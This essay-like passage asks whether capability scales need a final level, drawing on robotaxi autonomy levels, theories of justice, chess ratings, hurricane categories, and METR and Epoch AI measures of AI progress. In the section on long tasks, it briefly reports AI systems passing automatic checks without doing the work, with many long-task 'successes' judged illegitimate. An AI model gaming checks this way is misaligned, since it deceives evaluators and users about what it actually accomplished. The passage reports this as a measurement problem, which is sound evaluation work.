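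The assumptions behind the calculation are harder to avoid. Lorenzo Strigini, quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), pointed out that the calculation assumes the system and the way people use it stay the same. When a developer updates its software or opens service in a new city, the earlier miles become weaker evidence.

### Robotaxis in late 2026

Driverless taxis are now an ordinary commercial service in parts of the United States, and they have covered about as many miles as Kalra and Paddock asked for. By September 2026, Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a driver, as Loupia (2026) reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. By Waymo's count, its cars had been in 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have been over the same distance. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less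 often than human drivers* describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

This is good evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers where they operate, but not that they have reached Level 5. Kalra and Paddock used the death rate for all driving in the United States because they had fully automated vehicles in mind, whereas Waymo chose where its cars drove. Similarly, a battery's years in Earth orbit are little evidence of how it would perform during nights on Mars.

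Waymo classifies its system as Level 4, and the service has clear boundaries. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities in September, after openings in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reports that the company announced nearly 250 square miles of extra coverage across five areas in late October. Some boundaries are legal. CBS News' *Waymo approved to start rides in Sacramento, San Diego* describes the approval Waymo received in August to expand its service in California.

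The boundaries can also shrink. Waymo stopped using highways in May after several cars drove into sections closed for construction, and it was returning to them by late July (Holt, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, 2026). In November, California ordered the company off the state's freeways after more encounters with construction zones, this time on Highway 101 (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). This limit is hard to classify as either legal or technical, because the state imposed it in response to how the cars drove.

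Waymo also suspended or restricted some services in May, when its cars encountered flooded roads in Atlanta and San Antonio. Engadget's *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take* uses the floods as an example of the limits that separate Level 4 from Level 5. They are a poor example, because a Level 5 car is also allowed to stop at a flooded road that no driver could manage. The construction zones are a better example, since human drivers get past them every day.

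Waymo can start or stop driving in a city, in snow or on freeways and stay at Level 4, as long as some designed limit on its operation remains. Most of the progress that robotaxi companies make therefore doesn't change their level but appears in a list of the places and conditions they serve.

### Can an unreached level guide design?

Level 5 could be useful even though nobody sells a Level 5 car. Engineers often work towards goals they may never fully achieve, such as an engine that wastes no heat. Level 5 might guide them in the same way, because working towards it means removing every restriction on a Level 4 system.

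Some evidence suggests that the ladder as a whole influences design. In 2023 Kim and colleagues drew on a workshop with seven experts from universities, government bodies and the car industry, along with manuals and media reports. They found that manufacturers can use the levels internally to set goals for new models, and concluded that such classifications shape how technology develops. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that the standard helped driving automation evolve. The standard first gave engineers a common vocabulary, and later editions covered the roles of people and then of fleet operators and remote assistants.

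This modestly supports the reply. The workshop was small and entirely European, and SAE International itself published the report by Eley and colleagues. More importantly, both works cover the whole ladder, so the benefits may have come from its lower levels. Kim and colleagues also found that manufacturers use the levels only to form a rough idea of the car they want. When development starts, they switch to specific features, and policymakers do the same when they write detailed rules.

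Level 5 gives a direction but not an order of work. A robotaxi company can't use it to decide whether to tackle snow or freeways first, or how safe the car must be in either. A usage specification is more helpful. A team that wants a Level 4 taxi for Denver can list the roads and the weather, test the car against them and find out what is missing. The team still has to choose a safety target, since J3016 doesn't supply one.

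A distant target can also mislead designers. Kim and colleagues report other researchers' criticism that the levels make replacing the driver completely look like the ultimate goal. The ladder has little room for designs in which the person and the system drive together, such as by both acting on the steering wheel. Such a design might be the safest choice for some cars, but a company that measured its progress by the distance to Level 5 would have little reason to try it.

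## Can things be ranked without a final goal?

People often rank things without knowing what the best possible one would be. A buyer can prefer one flat to another without having a perfect flat in mind. The argument against AI ladders assumes that grades do require a defined end point. Philosophers have debated a similar assumption about justice for some twenty years. They disagree about whether we need a theory of the perfectly just society to explain why one actual society is more just than another, or to choose between reforms.

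### Sen's mountains and paintings

The debate goes back to *A Theory of Justice* (1971) by the American philosopher John Rawls. Rawls thought philosophers should work out the principles of a perfectly just society before turning to actual injustices. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen replied in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that such an ideal is neither sufficient nor necessary for comparing two real options.

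A final goal isn't sufficient for ranking because knowing the best option doesn't put the others in order. Even if everyone agreed that the Mona Lisa was the ideal picture, that wouldn't help anyone choose between a Picasso and a Dalí. Sen has two objections to picking whichever is closer to the Mona Lisa. Pictures differ in several ways, so one might be closer in colour and the other in composition, and agreeing on the ideal doesn't settle how much each should count. Similarity to the ideal is also a poor guide to quality. Someone who prefers red wine to white may prefer either to a mixture of the two, although the mixture is closer to red wine than white wine is.

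Nobody needs to know that Everest is the tallest mountain in the world to compare Kilimanjaro with Mount McKinley. Measuring the two is enough to show that McKinley is about 300 metres higher. In Sen's political example, campaigners against slavery in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries judged it to be an intolerable injustice without first having to agree on what a perfectly just society would look like.

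A good set of comparisons may not identify a best option. Suppose that one new engine is quieter than another but burns more fuel, and that both beat an older engine on both counts. If the engineers can't weigh noise against fuel use, each new engine is what Sen calls "maximal" in *The Idea of Justice*, meaning that nothing else beats it, but neither is the best. The engineers still know that the old engine is worse than both. Sen thinks that more information will close some gaps in rankings, that others are permanent, and that a theory of justice should allow for both.

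Rawls's defenders can accept much of this. In the survey *Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory*, Barrett (2026) points out that Rawls never claimed people need an ideal before they can make any comparison. Rawls treated the injustice of slavery as a fixed point that every theory has to accommodate. The more interesting claim is that the ideal explains the comparisons, so that one society is more just than another because it deviates less from perfect justice. Some comparisons do work this way. In Barrett's example, a judge who had never seen Charlie Chaplin would have no idea how to rank the contestants in a Chaplin look-alike contest.

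Barrett doubts that justice is like the contest. Anyone who measures distance from an ideal must choose what to measure. If the ideal is a society without oppression, the distance is the amount of oppression. People can compare that amount in two societies directly, which makes the ideal redundant. An ideal is necessary only if the best value is in the middle of the scale. For example, a bath at 36 degrees is better than one at 41 if the ideal is 38, but worse if the ideal is 40. Barrett has never come across a plausible principle of justice with such a "sweet spot".

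Less engine noise is likewise always better, at least for people who live near airports, so engineers can rank nozzles by noise without a target. But there might be an ideal share of the driving for a car to do itself. If some cars are safest when the person and the system steer together, more automation makes them safer only up to a point. Ranking two designs for safety by their amount of automation would then require knowing roughly where that point is.

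### When a step up leads away from the top

Knowing which of two mountains is higher doesn't settle which one to climb. The philosopher John Simmons defended Rawls along these lines in *Ideal and nonideal theory* (2010). A climber who wants to reach the highest summit eventually but always goes uphill may end up on a lower one, with a valley in between. Similarly, a reform can make a society more just today but put a larger one out of reach. So whether a local improvement counts as progress depends on where it leads, and reformers can't judge that without knowing the goal.

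Barrett describes two ways this can happen, using the example of a country considering more generous welfare and more open borders. Some people worry that each reform would help by itself but that the two together would be disastrous, because the welfare system couldn't survive the extra immigration. Others worry that, even if the reforms would work well together, opening the borders first might reduce support for welfare and prevent the welfare reform.

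Gerald Gaus, another political philosopher, developed the mountain metaphor into a model in his 2016 book *The Tyranny of the Ideal*. Each position in a landscape is a possible society, and its height represents how just that society is. Neighbouring positions have similar institutions. If each institution contributed to justice independently, reformers could improve them one at a time and reach the highest peak. But institutions interact, so a change that helps alongside some institutions can do harm alongside others, and the landscape becomes rugged, with many separate peaks.

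A miniature landscape with seven positions in a row is enough to show the problem:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 (start) | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Steps from the highest peak | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A traveller starts at position 3 and moves only to higher neighbouring positions. Position 4 is lower, so the traveller goes to position 2 and then to position 1, which has no higher neighbour. The traveller has climbed from height 3 to height 5, but each step up also led away from the highest peak. To reach that peak, the traveller would have had to go down to height 1 and spend two steps below the starting height.

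Sen and Simmons are both right about this landscape because their claims concern different rows of the table. Position 2 is higher than position 3, and we can tell this from their two heights without knowing about position 7. But height is a bad guide to the distance left to the peak. Position 1 is the third highest but the furthest from the peak, while position 4 is the lowest but closer to the peak than the start is.

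Unlike Simmons, Gaus (2018) argues in *Political Philosophy as the Study of Complex Normative Systems* that if institutions interact in this way, we almost certainly face a choice between making local improvements and pursuing the ideal, which he calls The Choice. The local improvements are relatively certain, whereas we know little about societies very unlike our own. According to the *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2017), Gaus thinks that like-minded societies can picture very few alternatives, while diverse societies may picture more but disagree about what to look for.

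Going left takes the traveller to height 5 for certain. Suppose that the longer route, to the right, leads to height 9 if the map is correct and otherwise leaves the traveller stuck at height 2. If p is the probability that the map is correct, the expected height from going right is 9p + 2(1 − p). This exceeds 5 only if p is more than 3/7, or about 43 per cent. The calculation ignores whatever the traveller suffers in the valley.

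Gaus therefore mostly advises climbing. As Holbo (2016) paraphrases him in *More On Gaus’ The Tyranny of the Ideal*, you should probably head for the top of whatever mountain you are on, since you probably can't see the highest one from there. In *Political idealism leads us astray*, a review of the book for the Niskanen Center, Will Wilkinson raises the obvious objection that we have no reason to think we are on a tall mountain. He reports that Gaus nonetheless considers Sen "more right than wrong".

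Barrett is also sceptical of distant goals. Even the best forecasters do little better than chance on social questions much more than ten years ahead. The goal can also change as people learn more about justice and new technology alters which institutions would work best, so a society might accept years of sacrifice for an ideal it later abandons. But Barrett thinks critics of ideal theory often neglect the long run, and suggests giving extra weight to reforms that teach people something or keep other options open. This is a way to avoid getting stuck with institutions that are better than similar alternatives but not the best possible, without claiming to know what the best would be.

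### Progress away from a starting point

Mettler's inference from the dictionary, that maturity implies progress toward an end stage, resembles the common assumption that science makes progress only if it is approaching the truth. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn questioned this assumption in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He suggested that we could explain the success of science by how it develops from what people already know, without supposing that it is heading toward one complete and true description of nature.

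Kuhn compared this change of view to the reception of Darwin. By 1859 evolution was already a familiar idea, but the well-known earlier theories treated it as the gradual fulfilment of a plan. Darwin's theory had no plan, and natural selection produced even the eye and the hand by a process that moved "from primitive beginnings but toward no goal". According to Kuhn, the lack of a goal disturbed many people more than the descent of humans from apes did, because words like "development" and "progress" suddenly seemed self-contradictory. People who call a ladder without an end a category mistake are reacting in much the same way.

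In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn proposed a test. He imagined the scientific specialties as a tree growing from common origins, with two theories chosen from one line between the trunk and the tip of a branch, neither too close to the origin. A neutral observer should be able to tell which theory is later. The most useful criteria would include the accuracy of the theories' predictions, especially numerical ones, and the number of different problems they solve. Kuhn had no doubt that Newton's mechanics improves on Aristotle's as a tool for solving puzzles, and that Einstein's improves on Newton's. But he saw no steady direction in their accounts of what the world is made of. In some important respects, he thought, Einstein's general relativity is closer to Aristotle's theory than either is to Newton's.

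If Kuhn is right, scientists can rank theories without knowing how far any of them is from the truth. People who believe science does approach the truth can use the same test, since none of its criteria refers to truth as a goal.

However, the test only compares theories on the same branch, so it can't rank a theory in chemistry against one in geology. Kuhn also admitted that the list of criteria was unfinished. He observed that the winners of a scientific revolution will always regard it as progress, partly because they train the next generation, and that they tend to overlook what their field has lost. Problems that an old theory dealt with may drop out of the subject. Two scientists can also value both accuracy and breadth but choose different theories because they weigh them differently. Kuhn thought neither was necessarily making a mistake, because no neutral procedure would bring them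 to the same answer.

### Three systems with no order

Differences in weighting can not only divide opinion but also leave a group of systems with no order. This is easy to miss in Gaus's landscape because every position there already has a single height. Wiens (2017), in a comment on Gaus's book, warns that a metaphor can blind people to parts of a subject when they let it define the subject. The landscape metaphor leaves out how several qualities are combined into one height.

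Suppose that three systems have scores from 1 to 3 in each of three domains, where 3 is best:

| System | Writing | Mathematics | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

One simple rule is to prefer whichever system is better in most domains. B beats A because it is better at mathematics and planning. C beats B because it is better at writing and planning. For the systems to form a ranking, C would have to beat A, but A is better than C at writing and mathematics. Each system beats one of the others and loses to the other, so none is the best or the worst.

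In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet found this paradox in voting, where the rankings come from voters instead of domains. As *The Idea of Justice* points out, the rankings can also come from different kinds of reasoning, so a single person can run into the same problem. In the twentieth century, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved more generally that with three or more options, no method of combining rankings into one order satisfies a short list of conditions that each look reasonable. Two of these conditions are that no single ranking always prevails and that the order of two options doesn't depend on how a third is ranked.

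Adding up the scores avoids the cycle, but all three systems tie at 6. To break the tie, someone has to decide that one domain matters more, and that choice determines the order. If writing counts double, A comes first with 9, ahead of C with 8 and B with 7. B wins if mathematics counts double, and C wins if planning does.

Defining an end point wouldn't help rank A, B and C. Suppose everyone agrees the perfect system would score 3 in every domain. A matches it in writing but falls short by one point in mathematics and two in planning, for a total of three. B and C also fall short by three points. This is a numerical version of Sen's objection to measuring closeness to the Mona Lisa. We would still need to know how much a point in writing is worth compared with a point in planning, and a description of the perfect system doesn't include that.

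Some comparisons don't need weights. Suppose a fourth system, D, scores 3 for writing, 3 for mathematics and 2 for planning. D is at least as good as A in every domain and better in two. It matches B in two domains and beats it at writing. So D ranks above both, provided that every domain counts for something. Only its comparison with C depends on the weights, because C is better at planning. Sen similarly points out that when people disagree, the comparisons they all agree on still form a partial ranking. A ladder can therefore be useful even if it can't order every pair of systems, as long as nobody forces the remaining pairs into an order.

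### What each use of a ladder requires

People use a ladder to rank systems, to check whether a system has passed a threshold, and to judge how much work remains. Only the last use needs an end point.

Ranking requires only comparisons that don't go in a circle. This is usually easy with a single quality, such as engine noise. With several qualities, people need to weight them unless one system is at least as good as the other in every respect, as with A and D. They need a particular target only when the best amount of a quality is in the middle, as with the bath, or when the quality is resemblance to the target itself, as in the Chaplin contest.

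Checking a threshold requires only a criterion, a statement of what a system must do to pass. Suppose a job requires a score of at least 2 in both writing and mathematics. A passes, B fails at writing and C fails at mathematics. Each system clearly passes or fails, even though the three couldn't be put in order by majority. A mission specification is this kind of criterion, and each lower rung of a ladder can have its own, whatever the top rung is.

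Judging how much work remains requires an end point, a route to it, and some idea of how long each part of the route will take. In the seven-position landscape, a manager who counted improvements would have reported steady progress toward the highest peak, even though the first two improvements took the traveller from four steps away to six.

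## Which scales work with an open top, and does AI have one?

Chess players, weather forecasters and software companies have used scales without a final product for decades. Chess ratings have no maximum, the highest hurricane category has no upper limit, and the top level of a well-known ladder for software companies requires continual improvement. People can still use these scales to rank things and check thresholds, because neither use requires an end point. But each scale has to get its meaning from something else. Chess ratings are based on game results, hurricane categories on wind speed, and the software ladder on an audit. The time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, two prominent open-topped measures of AI, work most like chess ratings and share their weaknesses.

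### Chess ratings and the pool of players

The physicist Arpad Elo devised the rating system that the International Chess Federation (FIDE) adopted in 1970. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the result when they meet. If player A has the rating R_A and player B has R_B, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Suppose A is at 2000 and B at 1800:

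1. R_B − R_A is −200, and dividing by 400 gives −0.5.
2. Ten to the power of −0.5 is about 0.316.
3. E is therefore 1/1.316, or about 0.76.

A can expect 76 points from 100 games, perhaps from 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses. A rating gap of 400 would raise the expected score to 91, and a gap of 800 would raise it to 99.

After each game, the federation changes each player's rating by the difference between their actual and expected scores, multiplied by a constant. With a constant of 20, B would gain about 15 points for beating A, and A would lose the same number. Players who consistently score higher than expected gain points until their expected scores match their results.

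Chess ratings are defined without reference to perfect play, so they would not need to change if someone worked it out. Perfect play exists in principle because chess is a finite game, but nobody knows what it looks like except in positions with very few pieces left.

The formula uses only rating differences, so FIDE could add 1,000 points to every rating without changing any predictions. A player at 2000 is therefore not twice as good as one at 1000. But a 200-point gap means an expected score of 76 per cent for the stronger player anywhere on the scale, whereas an ordinal scale would only rank the players. Stevens called a scale with equal steps and an arbitrary zero an interval scale.

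Magnus Carlsen reached 2882 in 2014, the highest rating of any human. Rating lists for chess programs put the strongest ones, such as Stockfish, above 3600. Taken at face value, the gap of about 720 points means Carlsen at his peak would score fewer than two points in 100 games against them. So the scale continued well past the best human without anyone having to redefine the lower ratings.

The size of that gap is much less certain than its direction. Programs get their ratings mostly by playing other programs, and they rarely play people in serious games. If every rating in an isolated pool of players were 100 points too high, games within the pool would not reveal the error. A rating therefore describes a player's strength relative to a pool, and comparing pools requires enough games between them.

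Ratings also become less informative near the top. From the normal starting position, the best programs draw nearly all their games against each other. If one program wins 2 games out of 100 and draws the other 98, it scores 51 per cent, which corresponds to a rating gap of only 7 points. Organisers of computer tournaments often start games from lopsided openings and let each program play both sides, which produces more wins and losses.

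A single rating also can't represent a cycle, where A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A. The three systems that had no order when compared by majority of domains form a cycle like this. Elo gives all three players equal ratings, so it wrongly predicts an even game for every pair.

### Hurricanes above Category 5

The Saffir–Simpson scale, introduced by the US National Hurricane Center in the early 1970s, sorts hurricanes into five categories. Since 2010 the category has depended only on the highest sustained wind. Category 1 starts at 74 mph, and Category 5 includes all hurricanes with winds of 157 mph or higher.

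*The growing inadequacy of an open-ended Saffir–Simpson hurricane wind scale* (Wehner and Kossin, 2024) explains that Category 5 had no upper limit because people thought at the time that the wind, surge and rain of such a storm would together raze any structure. A stronger storm could do little more damage to a building that was already destroyed. That reasoning became weaker in 2010, when the scale stopped covering surge and became a measure of wind alone.

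Wehner and Kossin argue that Category 5 now groups together storms that differ in important ways. Between 1980 and 2021, 197 storms reached it. Five of them had winds above 192 mph, all in the last nine years of the period. The strongest was Hurricane Patricia, which reached 215 mph, according to CBS News. That is 58 mph above the Category 5 threshold, a larger gap than the 56 mph between the thresholds for Categories 1 and 4. Wehner and Kossin therefore describe a hypothetical Category 6 that starts at 192 mph, and their climate models project more storms of this strength as the planet warms.

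The main objection is that water kills more people than wind does. Wehner and Kossin themselves cite US figures in which storm surge caused 49 per cent of deaths from tropical cyclones, flooding from rain 27 per cent and wind 8 per cent. The manager of New Zealand's Tropical Cyclone Warning Centre, quoted by ScienceAlert, also considers water the most common and widespread source of damage. A sixth category would not communicate that risk. A storm's peak strength can also be a poor guide to what happens on land. Patricia, for example, had weakened to Category 4 by the time it reached the Mexican coast.

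Wehner and Kossin mostly accept this. They don't propose changing the scale, and they think researchers should first study how the public would react. But they think a Category 6 could make people more aware that global warming is increasing the risk from wind.

Both sides can have this argument because they still have the wind speed. Patricia's 215 mph is a measurement in ordinary units that doesn't depend on which other storms occurred, and anyone who finds Category 5 too coarse can use the speed instead. Meteorologists also don't need to know how strong a hurricane could get. Wehner and Kossin mention that the physics of storms might impose a limit, but if so, recent storms haven't reached it.

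### An audit of continual improvement

Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI) is a maturity ladder for organisations, originally those that develop software. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed it with funding from the US Department of Defense. At Level 1, work is largely improvised. Level 2 requires an organisation to plan and track its projects, Level 3 to use standard processes throughout, and Level 4 to control the important processes statistically.

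Level 5 is called "Optimizing". An organisation at this level must continually use its measurements to find the causes of problems, change its processes and check whether the changes helped. The level doesn't specify a product or a final state of the processes, so a bank and a missile manufacturer can both reach it.

An appraisal team can grade "continually improving" by examining a company's records and interviewing its staff. For example, the company might show that it traced a recurring software fault to rushed code reviews, changed the reviews and then recorded fewer faults. The rating expires after three years, so a company that has stopped improving can't keep the level indefinitely. Since appraisers look for a current activity, they don't have to recognise a point of completion, which Nolan's Maturity stage required.

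The disadvantage is that a process audit gives only indirect evidence about the product. Two companies at Level 5 can differ greatly in how many faults their software contains, and the ladder has no higher level to separate them. An audit like this could grade how carefully a company develops AI but not how capable the resulting system is, so measuring AI capability requires a scale closer to those used for games or wind speed.

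### How METR turns human time into a scale

METR, a Berkeley research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures them by the length of the tasks they can do. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to do it, regardless of how long the AI takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which has four main steps.

1. METR assembles a suite of self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program can score each of them automatically. The suite it used in early 2026 had 228 tasks.
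2. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt the tasks while METR times them. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Where no reliable measurement exists, METR uses an estimate.
3. The AI system attempts each task several times, usually six.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the human time, and finds the time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. This is the 50 per cent time horizon.

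The curve has the form

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t),

where p is the chance of success and t is the human time in minutes. The number α is higher for a more capable system, and β sets how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. When p is 50 per cent, the left side is zero, so log₂(t) must equal α/β. Take an imaginary system with α = 4 and β = 0.5:

| Human time | log₂(t) | α − β × log₂(t) | Chance of success |
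|---|---|---|---|
| 64 minutes | 6 | 1 | 73% |
| 256 minutes | 8 | 0 | 50% |
| 1,024 minutes | 10 | −1 | 27% |

Its 50 per cent horizon is 256 minutes, and its 80 per cent horizon, from the same curve, is about 37 minutes.

The time-horizon measure uses nearly the same mathematics as Elo, with tasks in place of opponents and the logarithm of the time a human needs for each task in place of an opponent's rating. A system's horizon is the length of task at which it would succeed half the time. The great advantage over Elo is that the result is in hours, which people can understand without knowing the other systems in the comparison.

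METR found that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on every two-hour task. METR also timed people who had little background knowledge of each task, and it compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would often be faster.

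Horizons have grown very quickly. The figures below come from different versions of the task suite, so they are only roughly comparable, especially the last one.

| System | 50% time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | Nguyen and Fithian |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | Cotra |
| GPT-6 Astra | About a working week | Faisal |

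*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data. Cotra predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March considered that much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). METR published the newest figure in an update on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the update and cites The Information for the result that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. However, the systems still fell short of people on work that requires judgment and has no answer to check.

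According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a METR report in May put the horizons of the best public systems at about 12 hours for 50 per cent success, but only about an hour and a half for 80 per cent. A manager who needs reliable work would care more about the 80 per cent horizon.

### Why the longest horizons are the least certain

In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite. The same problem arises with chess programs that draw nearly every game. METR locates the 50 per cent point by observing where a system starts to fail, and a system that succeeds on nearly everything gives it few failures to use. If a system solved every task, the results would be consistent with any sufficiently large horizon.

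Cotra, who works at METR, described the suite in March as nearly saturated. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 hours, close to the central estimate for Opus 4.5, to 66 hours.

Adding longer tasks helps narrow the uncertainty. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest.

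Measuring them all would be expensive. Four attempts at a 40-hour task take up to 160 hours of expert work, and METR can use only the attempts that succeed. Nguyen and Fithian thought it would be difficult to extend the suite beyond the roughly 30 hours it then covered. METR has since extended it with tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled the November update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

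Real successes are also harder to recognise on longer tasks. An AI system can sometimes pass the automatic check without doing the work. Metavert reports that, on tasks of more than eight hours in the older suite, reviewers judged at least 16 per cent of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate. Chess doesn't have this problem, because a checkmate is always a real win.

Errors in the human times affect individual horizons more than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results under different assumptions about those times. If the times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts would raise them by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, because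 an error that multiplies all horizons equally doesn't affect how fast they grow. The growth rate could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger experts, but this remains untested.

### Whether every doubling is the same size

On METR's usual chart, a move from 3 minutes to 30 looks as large as a move from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both multiply the horizon by ten. To test whether the two moves really are equal, Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 AI systems to estimate how difficult each task was for AI, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time.

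Difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A system that can do a 3-minute task usually has almost the ability it needs for a 30-minute one. Moving from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour ones is much harder. The curves also predicted held-out results better than the straight line did.

A ten-hour horizon is twice as long as a five-hour one, but a system with the longer horizon need not be twice as capable, because the hours measure how long the tasks take people, not the system's capability. This is the main difference between human time and wind speed, which is the very quantity the hurricane scale measures.

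The overall trend largely holds despite this criticism. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the systems' estimated ability without converting it to time, the chart looked almost identical to METR's original. They suggest that METR may have been measuring general ability on its suite of tasks. But they see no reason why the relationship between time and difficulty should stay the same for much longer tasks, so a future doubling of task length could be unusually easy or hard.

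A different mix of tasks would also give different horizons. METR expects that horizons across all economically valuable work would range over several orders of magnitude, and it has found that AI systems do much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when an automatic test scores it. A horizon therefore depends on the pool of tasks, much as a chess rating depends on the pool of players.

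### Joining 41 benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers a much wider mixture of tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, calculates it from 41 benchmarks, which are standard scored tests. A benchmark stops being useful once the best systems get nearly everything right. A benchmark from 2023 may be too easy for today's systems, and one from 2026 may be too hard for systems from 2023, so comparing systems across several years requires a way to connect the tests.

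The connection comes from item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing. Examiners use it to compare students who sat different papers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea by placing the capability of systems and the difficulty of benchmarks on the same numerical scale. A system's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))),

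where C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is the steepness of the benchmark's curve. A system whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. This is again Elo's formula in slightly different form, with benchmarks as the opponents.

A small example shows how two systems can be compared without a shared test. Suppose that both benchmarks have a steepness of 0.1:

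1. An old system scores 50 per cent on the easy benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty.
2. A middle system takes both tests. It scores 88 per cent on the easy one, which puts it 20 points above that benchmark, and 50 per cent on the hard one. The hard benchmark is therefore 20 points more difficult than the easy one.
3. A new system takes only the hard benchmark and scores 73 per cent, which puts it 10 points above it.
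4. The new system is therefore 30 points above the old one.

The middle system links the systems on either side of it. Epoch AI doesn't know the steepness in advance, so it estimates capability, difficulty and steepness together from many systems and tests.

The data can't determine where the scale starts or how large a point is. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the organisation chose to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, on its medium setting, at 150, much as the Celsius scale puts the freezing and boiling points of water at 0 and 100 degrees. GPT-5's 15 per cent higher score therefore doesn't mean that it is 15 per cent more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI describes an ECI value on its own as "an abstract number", and publishes curves that convert it into expected scores on particular benchmarks.

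Nguyen and Fithian see this as a trade-off. METR ties its scale to human time, which makes the results easy to interpret but requires a human completion time for every task. Epoch AI's scale doesn't use human times, so it can include many more kinds of test, but its numbers are harder to understand.

An ECI score also depends on which benchmarks are included. According to *Epoch AI*, an online profile of the organisation, Anthropic uses a version of the index with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Too few results connect the two sets to compare Anthropic's scores with the public ones, so a 160 on one index may not mean the same as a 160 on the other. Epoch AI planned to let users choose their own subset of benchmarks, which would show how much a ranking depends on the choice.

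Epoch AI calls the index "saturation-proof", which is true only as long as somebody keeps producing harder tests. If the best two systems scored close to 100 per cent on all 41 benchmarks, the model would have very little information to separate them. Epoch AI can fix this by making the test harder, as the tournament organisers did with their lopsided openings, and it can add new benchmarks without starting a new scale.

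Some people have used ECI scores to estimate the horizons of systems that METR hasn't measured. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such estimates with figures from OpenAI and Google on the work AI does inside those companies. At 80 per cent success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that the charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice.

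The comparison is a good reason not to apply a benchmark horizon directly to office work. It is weaker evidence that METR's measurements are wrong, because the estimates combine two statistical models and the companies' figures come from different, messier tasks. A gap of this size is also within the range METR expects between kinds of work.

### From a number to a rung

METR's horizons and Epoch AI's ECI are numbers that neither organization divides into levels. But people can add levels to an open-topped number by choosing thresholds, as meteorologists did with wind speed. FIDE did the same with chess ratings. To become a grandmaster, a player needs a rating of at least 2500 and strong results in certain tournaments. The 2500 threshold makes sense without a highest possible rating, and it didn't change when programs passed 3600.

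The time horizon suits a maturity ladder better than the ECI does. A rung could require an 80 per cent chance of success on software tasks that take an expert 40 hours. People could argue about which tasks belong in the test, but they would know roughly what a system on that rung can do. A rung at 150 on the ECI would mean only that a system does about as well as GPT-5 on Epoch AI's mixture of benchmarks. To say more, someone would have to convert the 150 back into scores on particular tests.

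METR's unit limits how high such rungs could go, which matters for any attempt to grade systems above human level. METR measures a task's length by how long it took people who completed it, so a task that nobody can complete has no measured length.

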